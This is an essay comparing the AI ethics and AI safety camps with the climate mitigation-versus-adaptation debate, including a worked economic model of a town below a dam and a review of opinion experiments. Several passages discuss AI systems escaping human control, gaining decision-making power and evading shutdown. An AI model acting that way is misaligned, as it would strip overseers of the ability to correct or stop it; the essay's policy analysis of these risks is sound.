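The best-known ethics critics have hardly changed their positions. In January 2026, Bender (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent. Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award later that year, called claims of existential risk overblown in an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules meant to restrain them. In November, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she discussed with Duran (2026) whether the story of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme, and said that AI data centres aren't really necessary.

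The clearest change on the safety side is in how people argue. Häggström had used longtermist arguments and in 2024 still considered them valid, but he no longer liked using them in public. He preferred to say that AI might kill people now alive, along with those they love, within years. This argument doesn't depend on numbers about the distant future, so Gebru's objection to counting unborn billions does not apply. It also removes much of the contrast between present and future victims, since the people killed would include those AI already harms, such as migrants at automated borders.

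AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which makes it harder for critics to dismiss warnings as hype about weak products. Gebru's complaint about regulatory capture does not depend on the products being weak, because a company has at least as much to gain from writing the rules for a powerful system as for a weak one.

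## Which AI camp resembles which climate camp

Most people who compare AI with climate change want to show that present and future dangers need not compete. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) pointed out that climate researchers who study the present effects of warming don't usually condemn those who study its long-term effects, and that researchers who project the worst cases don't call work on heatwaves a waste of time. She thought the AI field could be like that.

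Piper was right about climate scientists, because two scientists who measure different effects of warming have little to fight about. But the AI camps should be compared with the people who wanted different responses to warming, whose bitter dispute lasted about two decades.

The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar comparison in July 2021, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He imagined someone arguing that because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that present and future warming are the same process, whereas today's narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. He had a point, since a biased hiring system does not become a machine that seizes power. But both could still have the same causes,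 such as companies releasing systems before anyone understands them.

Opponents of regulation also use the comparison. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* that research on AI could end up serving a preset policy agenda, as it thought climate economics had.

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, says that adaptation used to be "close to a dirty word". It asks whether AI safety has a "similar flinch", with research on controlling AI overshadowing other responses. The neglected work in this comparison is preparing society for powerful AI that nobody managed to stop, whereas in Piper's it would be the AI ethics camp's work on present harm.

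### AI ethics as adaptation and AI safety as mitigation

An adaptation planner and an AI ethics researcher both start with people who face harm today. Many of these people are poor or marginalised and did little to cause the problem. The benefits are also local, since a flood barrier protects one town and a fairer hiring system helps the people who apply through it. Mitigation and AI safety are both meant to prevent a larger harm later, and nearly everyone would share the benefit, so no single beneficiary has much reason to pay for the work.

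The adaptation and AI ethics camps also make similar demands about responsibility. Poor countries wanted polluters to pay for sea walls, and AI ethics researchers want companies to answer for what their products do. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, puts accountability ahead of "longtermist abstractions".

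The match is poor on measurement. In climate policy, mitigation was easier to measure than adaptation. In AI, ethics researchers can count false matches or rejected applicants, but safety researchers have no agreed unit for the risk of losing control. A donor who wanted measurable results would have leaned towards mitigation in climate policy but would lean towards AI ethics today.

In the climate dispute, people guarding against future harm accused those dealing with present harm of being a distraction, and some still do. An opinion article in Undark (2025) demanded that mitigation return to the centre of the climate conversation, and warned that adaptation would otherwise become "little more than a euphemism for abandonment". In AI, the accusation is mainly made in the other direction, by people concerned with present harm. Loi and his co-authors made a mild version of it, saying that they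 too took long-term risks seriously but objected to the weak analysis behind extreme predictions of salvation or doom.

Safety advocates have sometimes belittled ethics work. Alexander wrote that short-term and long-term problems were "naturally aligned", then admitted that he tended to put down research on the risks of narrow AI. He stressed that this was his own bad opinion and not the movement's. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) quotes a 2022 tweet in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that some people working on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. Both men described neglect or disdain, which is different from claiming that ethics work endangers the future.

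The reversal matters because the two accusations rest on different mechanisms, so one could be true and the other false. Climate advocates feared that adaptation would make people comfortable with emissions, since a town behind a sea wall has less reason to demand cuts. AI ethics researchers argue that work on extinction risk occupies the ministers, donors and journalists who would otherwise deal with biased hiring. They don't usually argue that it makes people comfortable with biased hiring.

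The two groups of accusers also differed in power. When advocates of emissions cuts objected to adaptation, cuts were already the climate treaty's official goal. AI ethics researchers believe the people they accuse have richer donors and better access to governments. In that respect they are more like the developing countries, which complained for years that the official agenda overlooked harm they were already suffering.

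AI ethics also fits poorly with adaptation because most people in the camp want companies to stop selling harmful systems, disclose their training data or build tools for narrower purposes, rather than leave the public to cope. A planner who designs a sea wall accepts that the water will rise, but Gebru, Bender and their colleagues rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to AI.

AI ethics resembles campaigning against air pollution more than it resembles building sea walls. Lovely writes that safety advocates often draw a similar comparison, asking whether concern about long-term climate change distracts from air pollution and oil spills. Soot from a coal plant harms its neighbours now, while the plant's carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. People who campaign against soot are trying to prevent harm, and they want to restrain the same plant as people who worry about warming.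 The two groups can still disagree about the remedy, because a filter removes the soot and leaves the carbon dioxide.

### Restricting AI and adapting to it

Policy on advanced AI has a closer parallel to mitigation and adaptation. A government can restrict which capabilities companies develop and who gets them, or it can reduce the damage once people have them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second approach adaptation and explicitly compares it with climate adaptation. It defines the term as reducing the harm expected from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread.

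They gave three reasons why restriction would not be enough. One is that restriction becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. A rule that applied to every system above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover small firms and perhaps private individuals.

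Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, small teams can remove them cheaply from models whose inner workings are public, and thieves can steal private models. The third reason is that restrictions also block good uses. A model without any knowledge of virology can't help a terrorist make a virus, but it also can't help a student or a vaccine researcher.

Their main illustration is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its computers. Restriction would mean keeping the model from the criminal or training it to refuse. If that fails, Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three later chances to limit the harm:

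- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or punishing offenders.
- Defence keeps an attempted attack from succeeding. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

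*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, suggests insurance or compensation for victims of ordinary email fraud. This is the closest thing in AI policy to loss and damage in climate policy.

Because it includes avoidance, adaptation to AI is a broader category than adaptation to climate change. A law that forbids police to use face recognition would count as adaptation, because the software still exists and other people can still buy it, though most people would call such a law prevention. Bernardi and colleagues say that much of the work on AI with modest capabilities already consists of adaptation, while work on advanced AI concentrates on restriction. This is plausible if adaptation includes bans on particular uses, but it doesn't mean that AI ethics researchers have spent their time helping people put up with AI.

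The companion essay uses road safety as its precedent for successful adaptation. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay credits speed limits, awareness campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving. It also credits seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, which are changes to the car itself, so the record supports using both approaches together. It also shows how long adaptation can take, since deaths had been rising for much of the century before they fell.

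### Adaptation buffers and resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner asked how much time society would have to adapt. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building safeguards into them.

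Toner accepted that terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. But she objected that while training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching an older model gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, she argued, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

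Toner concluded that governments should treat the delay before freely available models match a leading model's dangerous abilities as an "adaptation buffer". During this limited period, they know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Utilities could repair their software, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers, and health services could stockpile protective equipment. Suppose a leading model gains a dangerous ability in 2027 and freely available models match it in 2029. Defenders would have two years to prepare. A reliable forecast in 2026 would give them three, as would delaying the release of the free models by a year. Toner therefore supports modest restrictions to give defenders more time.

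Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the company was so worried about its Mythos model's hacking ability that it delayed general release and gave selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, temporary exclusive access to develop defences and share them. A company can therefore create a buffer on purpose, but the corporations it selects may benefit first. Small hospitals and water companies had to rely on whatever those corporations passed on.

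Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for adapting. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They also think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk and have founded a research organisation partly to work on it.

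The missing quadrant in their title comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Company leaders who expect a century of progress in a few years take only the potential seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors say that some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology down, also take only the potential seriously. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing professions and institutions by limiting the use of AI. In medicine, an enthusiast expects AI to cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

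Their argument depends heavily on organisations slowing the effects of AI, which would give society time to prepare. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own development, which could shorten that time. In their first tests, leading AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, which often include finding flaws in software. Hackers can also use AI without the delays that clinical trials impose in medicine.

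### Harms that leave nobody to adapt

The strongest objection to relying on adaptation comes partly from its supporters. Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage could become permanent before institutions respond.

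In the paper's example of losing control, companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. The proposed remedy is for public agencies to remove harmful AI systems from positions of power, as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. This works only if the agencies still have more power than the systems. The paper's defences include making sure that AI acts as people wish even when nobody can supervise it. That is the central problem of AI safety, so in this case adaptation has to include much of the work it was supposed to supplement.

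In climate policy, a hard limit is a point beyond which adaptation is impossible. *Is An Ounce of Mitigation Worth a Pound of Adaptation?* gives coral reefs and rainforests as examples, since they cannot adjust to much more warming, and concludes that mitigation has to come first. For AI, the hardest limit is extinction, because nobody would be left to adapt. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, argues that AI could kill everyone but finds no plausible way for climate change to do so.

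The case for adaptation is therefore strong for dangers like those people have survived before, such as fraud and most cyberattacks, but weak for a loss of control over AI. Biological weapons fall in between, because masks and vaccines would help but a single failure could kill millions.

### Differences in the evidence

Climate advocates who argued over adaptation mostly agreed that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, and they had the IPCC's reports on what was known. The AI counterpart, the International AI Safety Report, is still new. The two AI camps disagree about whether the main danger is real, and some people question whether AI is a coherent subject. Bender argues that John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s as marketing, to bundle unrelated projects together and attract funders. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on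 AI*, finds that much of the political left regards AI as something to hate, mock and ignore.

Disagreement over whether a danger is real makes the AI dispute harder to settle. When governments gave adaptation the same priority as mitigation, hardly anyone had to accept that a new danger existed. An AI ethics researcher who thinks extinction is a fantasy would have to accept that the danger is real before agreeing to give AI safety the same priority as AI ethics. The disagreement also changes what the distraction claim means, because if one danger is imaginary, money spent on it is wasted even when it takes nothing from the other.

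But agreement about the cause of climate change did not prevent the climate dispute, so better evidence might not end the one between the AI camps. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) separates the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. The AI camps are arguing about both, whereas the argument over climate adaptation was largely political.

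Uncertainty also makes it harder to prepare for harm from AI. Bernardi and colleagues say that AI causes harm much less directly and predictably than greenhouse gases do. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, considers this the most striking difference and gives the future of the labour market as an example. Oreskes and her colleagues had objected that planners could not estimate the cost of adapting to climate change without knowing what they would have to adapt to. This objection is more serious for AI, and it favours general preparations, such as backup power for hospitals, over defences against one predicted attack.

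### Differences in numbers, cost and speed

Almost everyone emits greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that this could make AI the easier problem to solve. The 2023 essay adds that safety measures for AI would cost almost nothing compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. Both points favour restriction, at least for the newest systems. They matter less for older capabilities, which more and more people can reproduce.

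Even a small number of suppliers can be hard to police. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant investment and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium.

In one respect, restraint also requires a greater sacrifice in AI than in climate policy. The same climate campaigner points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Clean energy can now compete with coal on cost, which wins over people who don't care about warming. The 2023 essay expresses doubt that safe AI will ever have a similar advantage over unsafe AI. Without one, voluntary restraint is less likely and binding rules are more important.

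An article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. If they are right, there is no time to put prevention first and prepare about two decades later, as climate policy did. But there would also be little time to adapt, so the same forecast is a reason to slow AI down.

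Speed also weakens the usual contrast between present and future victims. Discounting at 3 per cent a year lowers the value of damage avoided three years from now by less than a tenth. Emissions cuts take decades to have a noticeable effect on warming, but a company that withholds a dangerous model prevents its misuse at once. Mitigation is ordinarily undervalued partly because its benefits are discounted and delayed, but these reasons hardly apply to AI safety if the danger is as close as its advocates think.

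### Where industry stands

Fossil fuel companies had an obvious interest in denying climate change. The 2023 essay says that few people in the industry acknowledged the problem for much of the movement's history, though it cites no documents. Leading AI companies, by contrast, warn about their own products, so ethics researchers suspect that talk of extinction serves the companies by advertising their power and making them the natural advisers on regulation.

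Some evidence supports the suspicion. Belshaw, in *AIs and alignment with human values*, quotes a complaint that OpenAI lobbied for weaker regulation while publicly asking for more government involvement. Fear of AI has also helped AI companies more directly. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that AI could kill everyone, with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI development. According to Lovely, Altman said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get early funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

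Yudkowsky was trying to warn people, so the example shows that his warnings had commercial effects, not that he had commercial motives. Months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, so he evidently did not invent the danger to sell ChatGPT. Belief in the danger is also common among people with less to gain. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or more.

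Parts of the industry also dislike the warnings. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress, and described deaths that faster AI could have prevented as a form of murder. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes a wing of the industry that still considers safety concerns overhyped. If talk of extinction were generally good for business, these people would have little reason to attack it.

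But their opposition does not clear the leading companies of self-interest. Expensive safety tests could help a large company that already runs them and hurt the start-ups that Andreessen invests in. The article in Resources argues that AI companies have asked the US government to intervene partly because they cannot otherwise deliver the returns their investors demand. Critics can explain a request for regulation as an attempt to shut out competitors and lobbying against regulation as greed, so the claim that companies act out of self-interest is hard to test. Researchers could test it by comparing what each company said in public about particular bills with what its lobbyists asked for.

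The available evidence suggests that warnings about extinction sometimes benefit the largest companies, but commercial advantage does not explain why so many researchers believe them. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly suspect that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

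Industry could also exploit the case for adapting to AI, as opponents of emissions cuts exploited the case for adapting to climate change. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, argues that AI policy should concentrate on making systems secure and resilient, and that too much emphasis on stopping their spread would weaken American security and firms. The argument may be correct for capabilities that are already cheap. But a company could also use it to oppose any limits on its newest model, and neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues were defending that position.

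## When work on one danger weakens work on another

Climate advocates who distrusted adaptation expected people to do less to prevent a danger once they could protect themselves against it. A small model helps show when this would happen and whom it would hurt. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic.

### A town below a dam

Suppose a town council is responsible for an old dam. It can repair the dam, which makes a flood less likely, and it can also raise the town's houses, which makes a flood less damaging. Let m be the amount of repair (prevention) and a the amount of raising (protection), each ranging from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible).

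Repairs cost m², so each further step costs more than the last, as it would if engineers did the cheapest work first. Raising houses costs a² for the same reason. The chance of a flood is 1 − m and the damage it would do is 1 − a, so the expected damage is (1 − m)(1 − a). The council wants the smallest possible total:

m² + a² + (1 − m)(1 − a)

Suppose the building code forbids raised houses, so a = 0 and the total cost is m² + 1 − m. A little more repair costs 2m per unit and reduces expected damage by 1 per unit. The council should keep repairing until these are equal, at m = 1/2. Its total cost is then 1/4 + 1/2, or 0.75.

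After the code changes, extra repair still costs 2m per unit but saves only 1 − a, because raised houses would have escaped part of the damage anyway. The best level of repair is therefore m = (1 − a)/2, and by the same reasoning the best value of a is (1 − m)/2. Both equations hold at m = a = 1/3, where the total is 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9, or 0.67.

Prevention has fallen by a third, as the distraction claim predicts, but the council is better off, so less prevention does not by itself show that anyone has been harmed. The council repairs less because repair has become less useful, not because protection took money from prevention. It has no fixed budget, and its total spending on the two fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22.

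### People who cannot protect themselves

A village further downstream would be flooded too. It has no say over the dam and cannot raise its houses, so its expected harm is 1 − m, which rises from 0.50 under the old code to 0.67 under the new one. The total for both places, including the council's costs, rises from 1.25 to 1.33. The council gains 0.08, which is too little to compensate the village for its loss of 0.17.

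The suspicion of protection is sound in this case, because the people who decide can protect themselves and others cannot. But banning raised houses is a weak remedy. If the council counted the village's harm as its own, each extra unit of repair would prevent 2 − a of harm instead of 1 − a. The best choice would then be to repair the dam completely and raise no houses, for a total of 1.00. Ignoring the village raises the total by 0.33, and the ban removes only a quarter of that increase. Extending the protection to the village could do more. If the same spending also raised the village's houses, which is a generous assumption, the village's harm would be 4/9, or about 0.44, which is less than under the ban.

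Economists have found similar problems in models of countries. *On the Relationship between Adaptation and Mitigation* (Winkler, 2023) reviews models in which each country chooses its own emissions and its own defences. In most of them, a country that adapts more cuts its emissions less, and countries together adapt more and mitigate less than is efficient. *Greenhouse gas emission, mitigation and innovation of adaptation technology* (Onuma and Arino, 2011) studies a rich North that invents a better way to adapt. On its own, the invention benefits both North and South only if it is moderately effective. If it is highly effective, both can still gain under an international transfer system that taxes the North according to how much it adapts.

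Winkler also asked when a rich country would pay for adaptation in a poor one. If it acts only from self-interest, it will pay only when the project lowers the poor country's emissions, because it gains nothing else. Ordinary defences raise emissions, because a better protected country has less reason to cut them. The project must therefore also make emissions cuts cheaper, which few flood barriers do. This may help explain why adaptation funds struggle to raise money, though the model leaves out any sense of obligation, and rich countries do give some money for adaptation.

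### Work that serves both purposes

Suppose the town installs river gauges. They tell the dam's engineers when to release water and tell residents when to move upstairs, so they are worth most to a town that has done plenty of both kinds of work. The model can include this by subtracting s·a·m from the total, where s measures how useful the shared equipment is:

m² + a² + (1 − m)(1 − a) − s·a·m

Extra repair now saves 1 − a as before, plus s·a. Setting this equal to 2m gives m = (1 + (s − 1)a)/2. The problem is the same for a, so the best choice is m = a = 1/(3 − s). The formula works up to s = 2, where both reach their maximum.

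| Case | Prevention (m) | Protection (a) | Council's cost | Village's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection forbidden | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Protection allowed, s = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Protection allowed, s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Protection allowed, s = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each unit of protection lowers the value of repair by 1 because the two overlap, and raises it by s because they share the gauges. If s is below 1, protection and repair are substitutes. If s is 1, the two effects cancel. If s is above 1, protection and repair are complements, and the village is safer when the council is allowed to protect itself. A smaller s still helps, since prevention is 0.40 at s = 0.5, compared with 0.33 at s = 0.

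Climate policy has real counterparts to the gauges. The IPCC's 2007 examples include monitoring and reporting systems that cover both mitigation and adaptation, and training that improves a country's ability to do either. These examples show that s is above zero, but not that it is above one.

The word "complements" has caused some confusion here, and *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) separates its loose meaning from its technical one. Two measures are complements in the loose sense if it is usually best to use both and a greater danger calls for more of both. The town meets this test even without gauges, since 50% more flood damage would raise both m and a from 0.33 to 0.43. In the technical sense, cheaper prevention must also increase protection. The town fails this test without gauges, because if repairs cost a fifth less, m rises to 0.45 but a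 falls to 0.27. At s = 1.5, the same price cut raises both. Ingham and colleagues conclude that mitigation and adaptation are generally substitutes, but may be complements in the special case where the amount of mitigation affects the cost of adaptation.

### Locks, sprinklers and insurance

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the standard terms for this problem in 1972. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, explain that "self-protection" lowers the probability of a loss, as a stronger lock does, while "self-insurance" lowers its size, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Repairing the dam is therefore self-protection, and raising the houses is, somewhat confusingly, self-insurance. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

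Ehrlich and Becker found that bought insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, because both reduce what a person loses in a disaster. They also found that bought insurance can either discourage or encourage self-protection, such as fitting a good lock. Insurance reduces the loss from a burglary, which weakens the reason to fit the lock. But if the insurer charges less to people with good locks, buying a policy gives them a new reason to fit one. Protection can therefore increase prevention, even when the two share no equipment, if the price of protection depends on how much prevention people do.

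According to Courbage and colleagues, Howard Kunreuther and Alexander Muermann later studied a question relevant to the village's problem: how people act when their risk depends partly on their neighbours' precautions. If they can't coordinate, they take too few precautions. Making insured people pay part of each loss can partly correct this, because it gives them a reason to prevent losses.

Greater fear doesn't reliably increase prevention either. In the basic version of the theory, people who dislike risk more always choose more self-insurance but may choose less self-protection. A lock, for example, costs money whether or not a burglar comes, and the worst outcome is to pay for it and be robbed anyway. Campaigners who frighten people about a danger may therefore increase demand for measures that limit the damage more than for measures that prevent it.

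### What climate models find

Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, applied this theory to climate change and warned that mitigation policies could undermine adaptation, and vice versa, if governments ignored the links between them. The economist Richard Tol (2005), in *Adaptation and mitigation*, called the two "policy substitutes" but was less sure that they could be traded off in practice, noting that different people carry them out, over different areas and periods.

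A serious objection to the town model, in which one council chooses both m and a, is that in reality different people make these choices. A farmer decides which crops to plant, while a national government decides whether to tax carbon. The farmer does hardly any mitigation that adapting could reduce. For adaptation to reduce mitigation, ministers would have to notice that farmers were coping and relax the tax. Tol made an exception for "facilitative adaptation", meaning government action that helps others adapt, such as support for a malaria vaccine. The same cabinet may decide on both this kind of help and emissions cuts, and the two compete for money.

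Cutting emissions can also weaken protection against the effects of warming. Tol's 2003 working paper for the same article describes a study of malaria in Africa. If the Kyoto Protocol had no effect on African economies, it would reduce malaria deaths caused by warming by about 4 per cent. But costly emissions cuts might slow growth in rich countries and, through trade, in Africa, leaving less money for health care. In that case, the protocol would raise those deaths by about 4 per cent. Tol called the numbers very uncertain, and whether the protocol lowers or raises deaths depends entirely on how far the slowdown spreads.

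*AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) examines the trade-off for the whole world by adding adaptation to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Like the town model, it multiplies the damage that warming would do without adaptation by 1 − P, where P is the share that adaptation prevents. The cost of adaptation, as a share of world output, is 0.115 times P to the power of 3.6, so preventing twice as much damage costs about twelve times as much. Preventing all of it would cost 11.5 per cent of output, whereas the damage at 2.3 degrees of warming is about 1.9 per cent. Complete adaptation is therefore never worthwhile in the model, and the best policy uses both mitigation and adaptation.

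On average, the best policy prevents 33 per cent of the damage through adaptation, which matches the town's one third only by coincidence. Adaptation prevents more damage than mitigation until about 2100, and mitigation prevents more afterwards. If the world could use only one, it would be better off with adaptation. Making adaptation available also lowers the best level of mitigation, so de Bruin and colleagues treat the two as substitutes. They warn that policymakers who look only at the near future may adapt too much and mitigate too little. Later generations would then suffer more damage, like the village downstream.

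Several of the model's assumptions favour adaptation. It has one region, so no country can protect itself at another's expense. It leaves out irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and the IPCC noted that discounting gives such slow changes little weight in any case. It also assumes that adaptation brings its benefits within the decade in which people pay for it. That is reasonable for air conditioning but not for a sea wall, and it means that adaptation in the model never takes funds from mitigation. Klein, Watkiss and colleagues (2012), in *Can ‘1°C of climate change adaptation’ replace ‘1°C of mitigation’?*, argue that climate-economics models do not account for adaptation properly, and that adaptation cannot realistically make up for mitigation that governments fail to do.

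Results from a different model are more reassuring. In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013) find that the best plan is to invest early in mitigation and spend heavily on adaptation a few decades later. They say that the option of adapting lowers the cost of mitigation but does not justify delaying it, and they call the two complements, apparently in the loose sense. Their analysis also includes a target for stabilising greenhouse gases, and if a target fixes the amount of mitigation, adaptation can displace little of it.

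### Prevention and protection in AI

The town model fits AI best when everyone faces the same danger, such as criminals using AI to break into computers. Prevention m would then mean keeping criminals from getting that ability, for example by withholding a model. Protection a would be societal adaptation to AI, such as repairing software and training staff. If the large banks have repaired their systems, an AI company has less reason to withhold its model. Small hospitals that have not repaired theirs would be in the village's position.

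Testing is the most obvious shared input. If a public agency measures how well a new model can find flaws in software, the result can help a company decide whether to release it and help utilities decide what to repair first. Time is also a shared input. In Toner's "adaptation buffer", delay and defensive work make each other more valuable because defenders can use the extra time. These are good reasons to think s is above zero for hacking, but they don't establish that it is above one, so better defences could still lead companies to release dangerous models sooner.

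There may be no effective protection if people lose control of AI. The sensible choice is then the one the town made first, with a = 0 and m = 1/2. But decision-makers may believe in protection that does not work. Suppose the council raises its houses on foundations that the first flood would wash away. It chooses m = a = 1/3, as before, but the expected damage is 2/3 instead of 4/9. Its true cost is 0.89, compared with 0.75 if the code had forbidden raised houses, so even the people who decide are worse off. An AI company that relied on an untested method of shutting down a runaway system could make the same mistake.

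### Two dangers instead of one

The model doesn't fit the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety because the two camps mostly work on different harms. Raising houses makes the dam less worthwhile because it reduces the damage from the flood the dam is meant to prevent. A fairer hiring system doesn't reduce the damage from an AI that escapes control, so preventing that escape remains just as worthwhile.

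Suppose there are two separate harms, and let x be the amount of work on one and y the amount on the other. The total to minimise is x² + y² + (1 − x) + (1 − y). The best level of x is 1/2 whatever y is, so neither kind of work displaces the other. If both benefit from something shared, such as outside auditors' access to companies' systems, we subtract s·x·y from the total, and the best levels become x = y = 1/(2 − s). The two kinds of work are then complements for any s above zero, meaning that more of one raises the best level of the other, because there is no overlap for the shared benefit to offset. In this respect the AI camps have less reason for conflict than the two sides of the climate dispute had.

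Decision-makers are also less exposed to the harm from biased systems than to extinction. An employer that buys a biased hiring system can insure itself against lawsuits, while rejected applicants bear the harm. No insurance would protect the head of an AI company from extinction, so the company has some private reason to prevent it. That reason is probably too weak, because the company's owners would keep the profits from taking the risk while everyone shared the danger.

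The distraction claim now rests only on competition for limited resources, such as money and ministers' time. If the amounts of the two kinds of work, x and y, cannot together exceed 0.8, the best choice without a shared input is 0.4 of each, and any increase in one takes an equal amount from the other. This would be true even if they helped each other. The limit is probably tighter for ministers' time than for money, because donors who give only out of fear of extinction add to the money available.

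## What experiments and budgets show about distraction

In several large experiments, people who read about adapting to climate change mostly went on supporting emissions cuts, and people who read that AI could wipe out humanity mostly stayed worried about the harm it does now. But these experiments only tested public opinion, and researchers know much less about how ministries and foundations divide fixed budgets.

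Psychologists have two opposing predictions about how people respond to hearing about protection from a risk. Risk compensation, which climate advocates feared, means that people take less care because they feel protected. Risk salience means that hearing about a sea wall, for example, makes flooding feel real and so raises support for emissions cuts.

Risk compensation does happen in some other fields. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites an estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2 per cent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, so a fall from 15 to 10 per cent would raise deaths by about a tenth. But the review reports no evidence that seat-belt laws make people drive more dangerously. Insurance pays for damage that drivers do to others, while a driver wearing a seat belt still has good reason to avoid a crash.

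### Learning about adaptation

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one group of people about sea-level rise and how their own community could adapt to it. Another group skipped these questions. The first group was afterwards more willing to cut their own emissions, for example by flying less, whether or not they believed strongly in climate change. This looks like risk salience, but the questions covered both the rising sea and ways of coping with it, so thinking about sea-level rise alone might have produced the effect.

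Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave participants a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than other moderates did, and were keener to subsidise the technology, but liberals and conservatives did not react this way. A second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce the result. The effect may well be chance, since it appeared in only one political group and in only one experiment, but neither experiment gave any sign that learning about adaptation reduces support for emissions cuts.

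In the summer of 2014, researchers gave 800 people in the UK a short text that recommended either cutting emissions or adapting, through either personal or government action. On average, the choice of text made no difference to the study's six measures, which included support for mitigation policies and a direct question about whether adaptation made emissions cuts seem less urgent. But people who worried little about climate change to begin with were more willing to believe in it, and to support emissions cuts, after reading the adaptation text than after reading the mitigation text. Worried people leaned the other way. The most likely explanation is that people who dislike regulation start to doubt the problem when they hear that the solution is more regulation.

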